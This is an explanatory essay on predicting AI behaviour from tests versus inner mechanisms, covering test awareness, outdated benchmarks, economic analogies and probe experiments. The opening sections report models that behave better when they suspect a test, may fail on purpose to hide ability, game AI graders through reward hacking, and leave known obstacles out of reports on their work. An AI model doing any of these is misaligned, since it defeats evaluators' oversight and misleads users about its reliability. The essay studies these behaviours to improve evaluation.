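A test is a good basis for prediction only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

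An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 95% of the tasks that really are tests, and in 5% of ordinary tasks. Testers will measure a rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

while users will experience a rate of

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

A larger test would not help. With 100,000 test tasks, the testers would have a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

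A system might recognise every test and still behave as it would have anyway. The risk that recognition changes the results is probably greater for propensities than for abilities, since recognising a test doesn't help a system solve an equation it doesn't understand. But a system could hide an ability by failing on purpose, which would make its profile too low.

Testers can usefully compare how a system behaves when its output mentions a test and when it doesn't, but this misses any awareness of being tested that never appears in the output. Manek looked for such awareness by asking each model whether a text described a test or ordinary use, and by checking whether a *probe*, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, could tell the two kinds of text apart. For the smallest Llama model, the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.873, but the model's answers were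 right only 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing. Some of that gap may come from poor formatting, since only 60% of the model's answers were usable.

The models in this study were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and the results did not follow a simple trend. Among Google's Gemma models, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest to 0.586 for the largest. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. The study is a reason not to rely on a model's own answer about whether it recognises a test, but it doesn't show how the much larger models of late 2026 behave.

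Reports about GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to settle such questions from outside. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, it had the lowest rate of reward hacking of any model. But Mowshowitz, who reviewed the model and collected users' opinions, warns that people have to worry about reward hacking, and says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The published figures are compatible with three explanations. Mowshowitz may be using the term more broadly than Gray Swan does, users may give the model tasks unlike those in the scenarios, or the model may have recognised the scenarios as tests.

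The manager can reduce the problem by making her tests resemble ordinary work. She can send real letters through the usual software with the usual instructions. She can also have someone mark a random sample of 100 work orders that the system wrote in normal use, as strictly as the test was marked. If the system made errors in 4% of the test letters and 15% of the live sample, the test results understate its error rate in normal use, whether or not it recognised the test. This comparison works for errors that show up in the finished order, but much less well for rare and serious misbehaviour.

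### Systems and tests that go out of date

A system's ability profile doesn't change unless the system does, but a company may replace the model while the manager's staff go on using the same website. Romero and colleagues avoided this problem by rating all the questions in their battery with a single dated version of GPT-5.1. A user who can choose a dated version should do so and record which one she profiled.

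The scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a picture of what AI can do may become useless:

| Date (2026) | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini had the highest score of any leading model at the launch in March. The adapted setup accounts for part of the later rise in the headline figures, but scores in the standard column still rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months.

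Experts also misjudged which kind of weakness would last. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. By September, GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted setup, was using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

An update can also make a system worse in some respects. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but says it has trouble working out what the user wants, a problem he had thought was solved. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If the manager assumed a newer model must be at least as good at everything, she might stop checking the reports just when they had become less complete.

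Tests, like systems, go out of date. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes new benchmarks as appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

A test is least informative when all scores are close to 0% or all are close to 100%. In March, leading models scored so close to 0% on ARC-AGI-3 that the test could hardly separate them. By November, scores in the adapted setup were close to 100%, although the standard setup still separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. A top score also doesn't show how a system will do outside the test. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that a perfect score does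 not prove general intelligence.

The manager can detect an update by keeping a fixed, unpublished set of marked letters and running the system on them every month and after every announced change. With 100 letters, she would probably notice if the success rate fell from 95% to 85%, but not if it fell to 92%. She should include some letters that the system only just fails, because these will be the first to show an improvement. Once the system handles nearly all of them, she needs harder letters.

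### Symptoms and checks

More than one cause can be at work in the same set of failures, so the manager should change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy items, mostly in one direction | Propensity | Change the instructions and rerun the same items |
| Many results change after new tools, instructions or software | Setup | Run the same items under the old and new setups |
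| High scores on published items, low scores on new items with similar demands | Contamination | Write new items, or change the facts in old ones |
| Better behaviour in tests than in ordinary use | Test awareness | Mark a random sample of ordinary work |
| Forecasts get worse although the tasks and setup are the same | Updated system | Rerun a fixed private set of items |
| Nearly all scores close to 0% or 100% | Worn-out test | Add easier or harder items |

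## What knowing the mechanism adds in principle

The manager can do all these checks without looking inside the system. An engineer with access to its weights and software might find the same faults by examining how it works, perhaps before they spoil any work orders. But this takes far more work, and economists and philosophers argued about whether looking inside is worth the effort long before language models existed.

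### The billiard player who does no calculations

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman published "The Methodology of Positive Economics", an essay on how to judge theories. A later book about the essay, with the same title, calls it the most cited and most controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

Friedman suggested predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best paths, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates instantly. No player does this, but the predictions would still be excellent, because someone whose shots fell far short of the calculated ones would not be an expert. Friedman thought economists could treat companies the same way, as if they calculated how to make the most profit, whatever their managers really do. Both are functional models, like Dennett's intentional stance, so finding no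 formulas in the player's head would not prove the billiard model wrong.

On this view, a model's predictions matter, not the realism of its assumptions. A falling object covers about 16t² feet in t seconds if there is no air. A ball dropped from a roof falls very nearly 64 feet in two seconds, as the formula predicts, but a feather doesn't. The air pressure is the same for both, so measuring it would not show when the formula works. Friedman said people have to learn from experience when it works, and that the range of cases where it does is part of the model. A theory that includes air resistance is more accurate but would hardly help someone timing a ball dropped from a roof.

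The same reasoning supports ability profiles. Researchers can reuse one set of item ratings for many systems, including ones whose weights they can't see, whereas they might have to develop a new mechanistic account for each model.

The formula may fail outside the range where it was tested. For a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, it gives a speed of 800 feet per second after 25 seconds and still rising, but a real ball stops accelerating well before it lands. Someone who has only dropped balls from roofs can't tell where the formula will fail, but knowing that air resistance grows with speed would let them expect the problem.

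### Inside the gearbox

In *Gears vs Behavior*, the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines a sealed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements. The leading teams combine their programs into one that is extremely accurate, but no one can learn from it whether the box contains three gears or five.

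Suppose the gears are in a row, and the first has 20 teeth and the last has 60. The wheel turns once for every three turns of the crank, whatever gears are in between. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so with three or five gears the wheel turns the same way as the crank. Someone who knows that the gears are in a row can work out from the measurements that there is an odd number of them, but not how many there are.

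A mechanistic model is what Wentworth calls *gears-level*, meaning that it could predict all of a system's visible behaviour and still turn out to be wrong when someone looked inside. An engineer who opens the box and counts the teeth can predict the wheel's rotation without measuring it. She can also predict what will happen if a motor turns the crank much faster than a hand could. If the box has a switch that nobody has ever used, she can see that it disconnects the gears. The winning program has no data on the switch, so it would still predict that the wheel will turn.

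The switch is a stronger example than the motor, because no record of the box with the switch in one position can show what happens in the other. "One turn for every three" is a functional model, and it works with the motor too, until something breaks. Counting the teeth doesn't show when they will break, because that depends on what they are made of. The winning program might do badly at high speeds because it is so complicated, but that is a reason to prefer simple models, which need not be mechanistic.

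The manager's system could have a hidden switch of this sort. Suppose the software that passes letters to the model cuts each one off after 4,000 characters. None of her test letters was that long, so her record shows no problem. A programmer who read the code could find the limit in minutes, before the software cut off a tenant's report of a gas leak on the last page of a long letter.

Wentworth accepts that a model that doesn't describe a system's inner workings can predict very well if there is plenty of data and neither the system nor its conditions change.

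### Why old patterns fail under new policies

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s. In almost a century of data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The main forecasting models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could not support such conclusions, however accurate their short-term forecasts were. People base their decisions on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so a pattern measured under the old policy may disappear under the new one. This argument is called the Lucas critique.

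One of his examples concerns sellers who can see the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. If a seller's price rises unexpectedly, customers may want more of that product, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which isn't. The seller can't tell which, and assumes it is partly each. Across the whole economy, this gives

output above normal = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

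Here β is how strongly sellers respond when they think their own goods have become more valuable, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to this. The share depends on how much prices usually vary:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expect. Suppose the two variances are equal, so θ is 0.5, and β is 1.

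| Inflation | Expected inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 2% | +1% |
| 6%, as a lasting policy | 6% | 0 |

An economist who had seen only the first three cases would draw a straight line through them and predict that inflation of 6% would raise output by 2%. That prediction would be right for a single year in which the inflation surprised everyone. Once people expect 6%, the gain disappears. If the new policy also triples σ² by making inflation less predictable, θ falls to 0.25 and a surprise has only half its former effect.

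The errors can be large. In another example, Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect as if companies expected it to be permanent. If companies expect the credit to be available for about one year and then unavailable for about five, they have a reason to buy while they can. Lucas calculated that this could make the effect about 4.5 times as large, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this figure.

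In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. Wentworth points out that Friedman and another economist, Edmund Phelps, had used models of what individual people expect to predict that the Phillips curve would break down. Keynesian economists disputed that the critique explained what had happened, so this episode supports the critique less strongly than the reasoning behind it does.

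*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for programs that learn to simulate an economy. A user can replace the old policy with a new one and still get correct predictions if the program has learned people's responses separately from the government's policy, but not if it has learned only the combined result. The proof assumes that people's preferences and the available technology stay the same when the policy changes, and if they don't, both kinds of program can be wrong.

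### Which changes to an AI system are of this kind

Many changes leave a functional model usable. If more tenants start reporting several faults, the manager only has to reweight her success rates. The Lucas critique applies when people or systems respond to the change.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that deploying an AI system is itself a change of this kind, so test results may not predict how the system will perform once others adapt to it. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to AI systems and that competitors may respond in hostile ways.

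Suppose the manager uses her system to rank letters by urgency. Last year, 95% of the letters containing the word "flood" were about real emergencies. Tenants notice that this word brings a plumber the same day, and some start using it for dripping taps. Soon only 40% of these letters are about emergencies, and the rankings are much worse, although the system hasn't changed. An engineer who understood its internals could have warned her that it relied heavily on one word. But the manager would need a model of the tenants to predict how quickly they would exploit this.

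The critique is therefore a reason to understand whatever is going to respond, which may not be the AI system.

| Change | Effect on predictions | What it would help to understand |
|---|---|---|
| More letters report several faults | Success rates for each kind of letter still hold | Only the new mix of letters |
| Tenants learn which words get a quick response | Old links between wording and urgency fail | How tenants respond |
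| Staff check less because the system is usually right | More errors reach tenants, although the system makes no more of them | How staff respond |
| A developer starts training for a benchmark | Scores overstate ability on other tasks | How the developer trains its systems |
| The system recognises tests and behaves differently in them | Test results don't carry over to ordinary use | The system's internals |

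An update or a new tool can make an old profile of an AI system's capabilities wrong, even if nobody responds to the change. Knowing what changed inside could help, but testing the system again may be easier.

### How much behaviour reveals about structure

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved that an experimenter cannot narrow a machine down to one possible mechanism just by pressing its buttons and watching its output. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the next button press together determine the next state. For any finite experiment on one of these machines, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further test.

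Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp has been lit after each of 1,000 presses. The lamp may be lit after every press, or the box may count the presses and turn the lamp off at the 1,001st.

The result changes if the experimenter knows how large the machine can be. If the box has at most 1,000 states and the lamp lights on each of the first 1,000 presses, it will always light. By then, the box has either been in every state or returned to an earlier one, in which case it will repeat the same sequence forever. Moore proved that a limit on the number of states also makes it possible to identify a machine with several buttons, if the machine has no redundant states and can get from any state to any other. Without the second condition, an early press might put part of the machine permanently out of reach.

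Even then, the experimenter learns only how the states are connected, not what the machine is made of, so three gears and five gears would still look the same. The size limit also helps little with real computers. A memory of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10³⁰¹, which is too many for anyone to finish the experiment.

Knowing how something was made can narrow down the possibilities much faster. Wentworth cites Rudolf Wolf, a Swiss astronomer who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and found them slightly biased. In 1979, the physicist Edwin Jaynes considered how someone might have made the dice. The last cut would be the hardest to get even, and the hollowed-out spots would make some faces lighter than others. He concluded that the white die was slightly shorter between the 3 and 4 faces than in the other two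 directions. Anyone who found the die could check this with callipers, so Jaynes had used the dice's behaviour to build a partly mechanistic model.

Behaviour can also rule out some mechanisms. If the wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably doesn't contain a large flywheel. Similarly, if the system handles a letter equally well whichever letters came before it, the system probably isn't carrying information from one letter to the next.

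### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent.

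This dispute makes no difference to predicting the machine's replies during the first hour. An observer could predict them quite well by treating the machine as Aunt Bertha, and knowing that it used a table wouldn't help unless the observer could read the table. After an hour the stored conversations run out, and an observer would need to know the mechanism, not just have read the conversations, to expect this.

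Block considered the objection that his machine, which looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations, is too big to exist. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what "intelligence" means. That answer works for his purpose, but real systems are limited in size. No language model has room for such a table, so an observer can infer that a model that replies sensibly to almost anything must work out many of its replies.

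The size limit is much less useful for tests. All 16,108 of ADeLe's items and their answers would fit on a phone, so a model could in principle pass the whole test from memory. Block also suggested a smaller machine that combined some stored conversations with a few simple tricks, and thought it might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and lose track. Size limits therefore rule out pure memorisation only if the range of possible items is huge and the tester chooses new ones.

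*What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that a system that does well across a range of tasks under uncertainty must contain some internal structure for making predictions, but the proof covers only the structure that those tasks test. *Behavior versus structure* argues that a system that seems to pursue goals on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system built to pursue goals should do so more generally.

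### Does an ability profile contain gears?

Wentworth's test can be applied to an ability profile by asking whether someone could prove the profile wrong by looking inside the system.

On one view, an ability score need not correspond to a distinct part of the system, and the method doesn't assume that it does. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science only summarises its success rates. Those rates would be the same if researchers examined Llama's inner workings and found no part specific to science. Two systems could also have identical ability profiles even though one stored facts that the other worked out.

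One reason to think the mechanism matters is that people also use ability profiles to explain failures and decide what to improve. Someone who says that a system fails because its quantitative reasoning is too weak seems to assume that one underlying ability helps with all quantitative items. Researchers could test this by switching off small groups of internal units in a copy of the system. If switching off one group ruined its work on fractions but not on probability, and switching off another did the reverse, that would be good evidence against a single quantitative ability. A developer would then have less reason to expect training on fractions to improve the system's work on probability.

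The first answer is right about the profile, because its success rates would still be correct. The second answer is right about the mechanistic explanation that people often add to the profile. Accurate forecasts are only weak evidence for that explanation, because a system with one quantitative ability and a system with several separate skills could have the same success rates.

Mechanistic models also contain functional ones. Lucas explained the behaviour of an economy by the decisions of individual sellers, but he assumed that sellers made the best use of the information they had, much as Friedman assumed that the billiard player knew physics. Likewise, an engineer who says that a group of units detects missing flat numbers is describing the group by what it does, and someone who looked inside it could find that it detects short addresses instead.

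### When a mechanism is too small or too large

A complete description of a mechanism may be too large to use. Block imagined a computer that predicts what a person will do by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. He accepted that this might be beyond any computer. Even if a computer could do it, it would produce one prediction at a time and would not describe in general what the person was good at.

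Anyone who has an AI system's weights and software has its complete mechanism. Running a copy with the same settings shows what the system will do with a given letter, but takes as much computation as running the original. The manager would still have to check the resulting work order, and she would have no estimate of how the system would handle next month's letters.

Partial knowledge of the mechanism is easier to use, but it may miss most of what matters. In an invented example using the manager's earlier values, a correct work order gains one unit and a wrong one loses nine. Out of 1,000 letters, the system would get 900 right and 100 wrong, so delegating all of them would gain nothing overall. An engineer finds the internal cause of 15 of the failures and can identify those letters perfectly. The ability profile, which is less precise, flags 200 letters, of which the system would get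 60 wrong and 140 right.

| Letters given to staff | Failures avoided | Successes given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those the engineer identifies | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Those the profile flags | 60 | 140 | 400 |
| Both | 66 | 140 | 454 |

The last row is for the case where the profile had already flagged nine of the engineer's 15 letters. The engineer understands some failures completely, but the profile is worth about three times as much as that understanding because it covers many more failures.

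Partial knowledge of a mechanism can also fail when conditions change, which is when it should be most useful. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that other economists had shown Lucas's own approach to be open to the Lucas critique. Similarly, if the units the engineer found detect missing flat numbers only in letters written in English, her predictions will fail when tenants start writing in Polish.

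Understanding a mechanism also has to save enough time to justify the effort. If it takes 200 hours and saves ten hours of testing each time conditions change, it takes 20 changes to recover the time, and the developer may replace the model before then. Looking for the 4,000-character limit is much easier to justify, because a programmer can find it in minutes and it may still be there after the model has changed.

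An observer can also use both kinds of model, as Newell recommended. In the example, adding the engineer's findings to the profile raises the gain from 400 units to 454. The extra 54 units would justify a few minutes of reading the software, but probably not 200 hours of research. With real systems, only experiments can show how much the internal information adds.

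## Tests that compare outside and inside predictors

Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025. In most of them, they build two or more predictors for the same model, give each a different amount of access to it, and compare how well the predictors distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Access | What the predictor uses | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The task and the model's replies | Any user |
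| Output probabilities | How likely the model rated each possible next word | Users of services that reveal these numbers, and anyone with the weights |
| Activations | The numbers a network computes on the way from input to output | Anyone with the weights |
| Identified mechanism | The particular activations that carry the solution | Anyone with the weights and a tested account of how the model solves the task |

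The first three kinds of access lead to functional models. A probe reads activations but does not identify which of them cause the answer. Only the last kind of access requires a mechanistic model.

### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested how well they could predict a model's success without seeing its activations. After the model answered a question, they asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions about its answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability it gave to "yes" each time. They then trained a predictor that converts a weighted sum of these probabilities into a chance of success.

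The method doesn't require the model to reply truthfully. One question asks whether the model's responses are free from bias, which has little to do with whether it got a date right. But if the probability of "yes" tends to be slightly lower after wrong answers, the predictor can use that difference. GPT-4 wrote 40 of the questions, and nobody had to adapt them to a particular task.

This method usually did better than a probe on open-ended questions. The difference was largest when the researchers trained the predictors on one set of questions and tested them on another. The table gives the AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. SQuAD contains questions about short passages, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

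| Trained on, tested on | Probe | One question about confidence | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Natural Questions | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions, SQuAD | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The probe did no better than guessing on the new questions. But in the second row, the full set of follow-up questions did hardly any better than showing the model its own answer and asking how confident it was.

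The probe may also have been weaker than it could have been. It read the activations only at the last word of the text, and the best place to read varies from model to model. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, trained probes at different layers (the successive stages of a network's computation) to predict whether programs would work. For one model, the probe at the final layer scored 40% higher than the one at the first layer. For another, the choice of layer hardly mattered, and for a third, the best layer depended on which word the probe read. Sam and colleagues therefore showed that follow-up questions can predict better than a simple probe, but not how they compare with a carefully placed one.

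The housing manager could use this method with a model on a company's servers. If the company hides the probabilities, she can ask each question several times and count how often the model answers yes. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than two points. But asking 50 questions ten times each would require 500 short replies for every letter. She would also have to run the system on the letter first, so unlike an assessor, this method could only help her choose which finished work orders to check.

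Sam and colleagues could also use the replies to the follow-up questions to tell models of different sizes apart, often almost perfectly. A user could therefore repeat the questions to check whether a company had quietly substituted a smaller model.

### What a model's own activations add

A probe that predicts a model's success may detect information available only inside the model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact it needs. Or the probe may detect only how hard the question is, which an outsider could judge from the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities using three models of similar size, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

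Researchers trained two probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's activations as it read the question, and the other used Gemma's activations as Gemma read the same question. If Llama's activations contained private information about its chances of success, the first probe should have done better.

On the full set of mathematical questions, other models' activations predicted a model's success as well as its own did. On the full set of factual questions, the same was true for two of the three models. One reason is that the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma would fail was also a good sign that Llama would.

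The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. This makes sense if the advantage comes from memory. An outside predictor can tell that a question about a minor nineteenth-century painter is hard, but not whether this particular model has learned the answer. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is easier to see in the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions also grew through the layers of the network, as one would expect if the model was gradually retrieving a memory.

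Most of what the probes detected was also available from outside, which is good news for people without inside access. The manager's letters contain nearly all the facts the system needs, so they are probably more like the mathematics problems than the factual questions. The three models had only seven to nine billion weights, but a test with a 32-billion-weight model gave the same overall result.

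Experiments with text alone have given mixed results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), five models predicted whether each of five models would answer correctly, and they had no consistent advantage in predicting their own success. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that an observer predicts a model's behaviour better from the model's explanation of its own answer than from an explanation by a model of another family that gave the same answer. These findings are compatible because they concern different predictions. A model's explanation may reveal something about how it chooses its answers even if the model is no better than others at judging whether they are right.

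### Checking whether the model uses its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made the strongest case for using a model's internal workings to predict its behavior. If researchers know how a model solves a task when it succeeds, they can check whether it is using the same method on a new input. If it isn't, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

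One task is to find the name that appears only once in a short text, such as "Anna and Tom were at the office. Anna gave a book to". The right answer is Tom. Earlier research had found that models determine whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copy the name from that position. The position is the internal variable they use to solve the task.

The first step is to find where the model stores this variable. Huang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had solved, copied part of the activations from one into the other, and let the model finish. In symbols,

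patched activations = A + P(B − A)

where A and B are the activations for the two sentences and P keeps only the part they want to copy. A computer searches for the P that makes the answer change as the variable would predict. Suppose A comes from the sentence about Anna and Tom, where the unrepeated name is second, and B comes from a sentence where it is first. If P has captured the position, the patched model should answer "Anna". The best place to look was around layers 9 to 12, at the point where the repeated name appears again.

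The second step tests a new sentence, such as one with Chinese names. The researchers copy the located part of its activations into many sentences that the model has already solved. If the model answered the new sentence with the name that appears first, it should do the same for each patched sentence. The score is the share of patched sentences for which it does. A high score means the new sentence produced a clear value for the position, which the model can use as it normally does. A low score suggests the model reached its answer in some other way.

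The table compares this check with a confidence score and a probe on two of the tasks. The confidence score is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and the probe uses the activations at the last word of the prompt.

| AUROC | Confidence score | Probe | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, familiar wording and names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
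| Multiple choice, familiar format | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

With Chinese names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The other two methods became much worse at spotting its mistakes, while the mechanism check stayed almost perfect. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the mechanism check did slightly worse than the confidence score. These questions cover 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and the only mechanism the researchers knew was how the model turns its chosen option into a letter, which reveals little about whether it chose the right option.

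The other three tasks were judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues tested each of the five tasks under two changed conditions, such as spelling mistakes or a different currency. The mechanism check came first in eight of the ten conditions and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Some of the wins were small. In one Harry Potter condition, the check scored 0.772, compared with 0.739 for the best confidence score, and this gap was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

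The advantage grew as the model got worse at the task. In one series of tests, the model saw two example cities from the same country, each labeled with that country, and then had to name the country of a third city elsewhere. Its accuracy depended on which country the examples came from.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score (AUROC) | Mechanism check (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
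| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With examples from Suriname, the confidence score lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, while the mechanism check lost none. Someone who tested only with Vietnamese examples would see no reason to look inside the system.

The experiment didn't include an assessor trained on the demands of each task, so it doesn't show that inside information beats the best outside predictor. Such an assessor might have done poorly here, because all the sentences with Chinese names make nearly the same demands and would have received nearly the same forecast. It could perhaps have identified this kind of sentence as riskier, but the experiment didn't measure that. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the researchers reported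 only how well each method ranked them. To decide whether a chance of success is above 90%, a user would still need to calibrate the scores.

A more serious limitation is that the check worked best on tasks whose solution the researchers could write down completely. For such tasks, they could instead write a short program to check the model's answer, for example by finding the unrepeated name and comparing it with the name the model gave. The results for cities are more promising, because knowing that a model looks up a country doesn't tell researchers which country is right.

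### From names to computer programs

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried the same approach on a harder and more useful task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct, answering only yes or no. To predict whether those judgements were right, the researchers located the part of the activations that controls the answer and trained a probe on that part alone.

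When they trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another, this probe worked best for Qwen3-Coder. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the model's confidence and, on average, 0.04 higher than that of the best method that ignored causes. The gain came from knowing where to read the activations, not from copying them from one program to another, as Huang and colleagues did with sentences.

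For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. When the researchers moved from a benchmark of programming puzzles to one of practical tasks that use existing software libraries, no method predicted the judgements reliably. A new programming language changes how a program looks but leaves the problem the same, much like the Chinese names, whereas a new benchmark also changes the problems, so the located activations may no longer be the ones that matter.

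Campos and colleagues also tried to predict directly whether the programs worked. These predictions carried over better between benchmarks, but largely because the predictors detected problems that the model tends to fail. This can produce a high score. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A predictor gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a working program with a broken one. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90, with each tie counting as half. But it gives all ten programs for a problem the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

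A predictor like this has learned about the problems, and someone rating the problems' demands from outside could learn much the same. Inside access would be more useful if it let a predictor pick out the one working program for the hard problem, but the predictors that Campos and colleagues tested could do this only to a limited extent.

Vu and colleagues reported larger gains from inside access. Their method learns which layers and words to read for each model, and it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with. For predicting whether complex programs work, its score was up to 111% higher. That is the largest gap in any comparison, so it doesn't show how large the typical gap was.

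### When an inside signal is only a shortcut

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Detectors that use activations to catch these mistakes usually beat those that use only output probabilities. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors on six models with a simple baseline that uses only how far into the description the object's name appears.

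| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities (two methods) | 0.70 and 0.72 |
| Activations (five methods) | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Position of the word, as a share of the description's length | 0.805 |

Models tend to name large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes later. Counting how many words come before a given word requires no inside access, and it predicted mistakes nearly as well as the best detector with inside access, which scored 0.813.

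Two of the five inside detectors did little more than measure how much text came before an object. Both use *attention*, the weight a model gives to different parts of the image and earlier text as it writes each word. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, these detectors rated it much less suspicious. When they instead replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, keeping the object in the same place, the ratings changed very little. Replacing the picture with a blank grey image also barely changed how well the detectors worked on one of the main models, which means they were hardly using the picture.

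The researchers then asked that model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Its mistakes came much earlier, and the two attention detectors fell to near chance. Other inside detectors, which compare the activations for a word with those for the image, held up better. So a detector that uses activations can still rely on a pattern that fails when someone rewords the request, just as an assessor can learn to predict success from the words "patient" and "dose".

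Combining detectors worked best. For the same model, word position alone had an AUROC of 0.83, and a predictor that also used all seven detectors reached 0.89. The two detectors based on output probabilities were among the weakest on their own but still improved the combination, because they detected some mistakes that the others missed.

### Finding hidden tendencies

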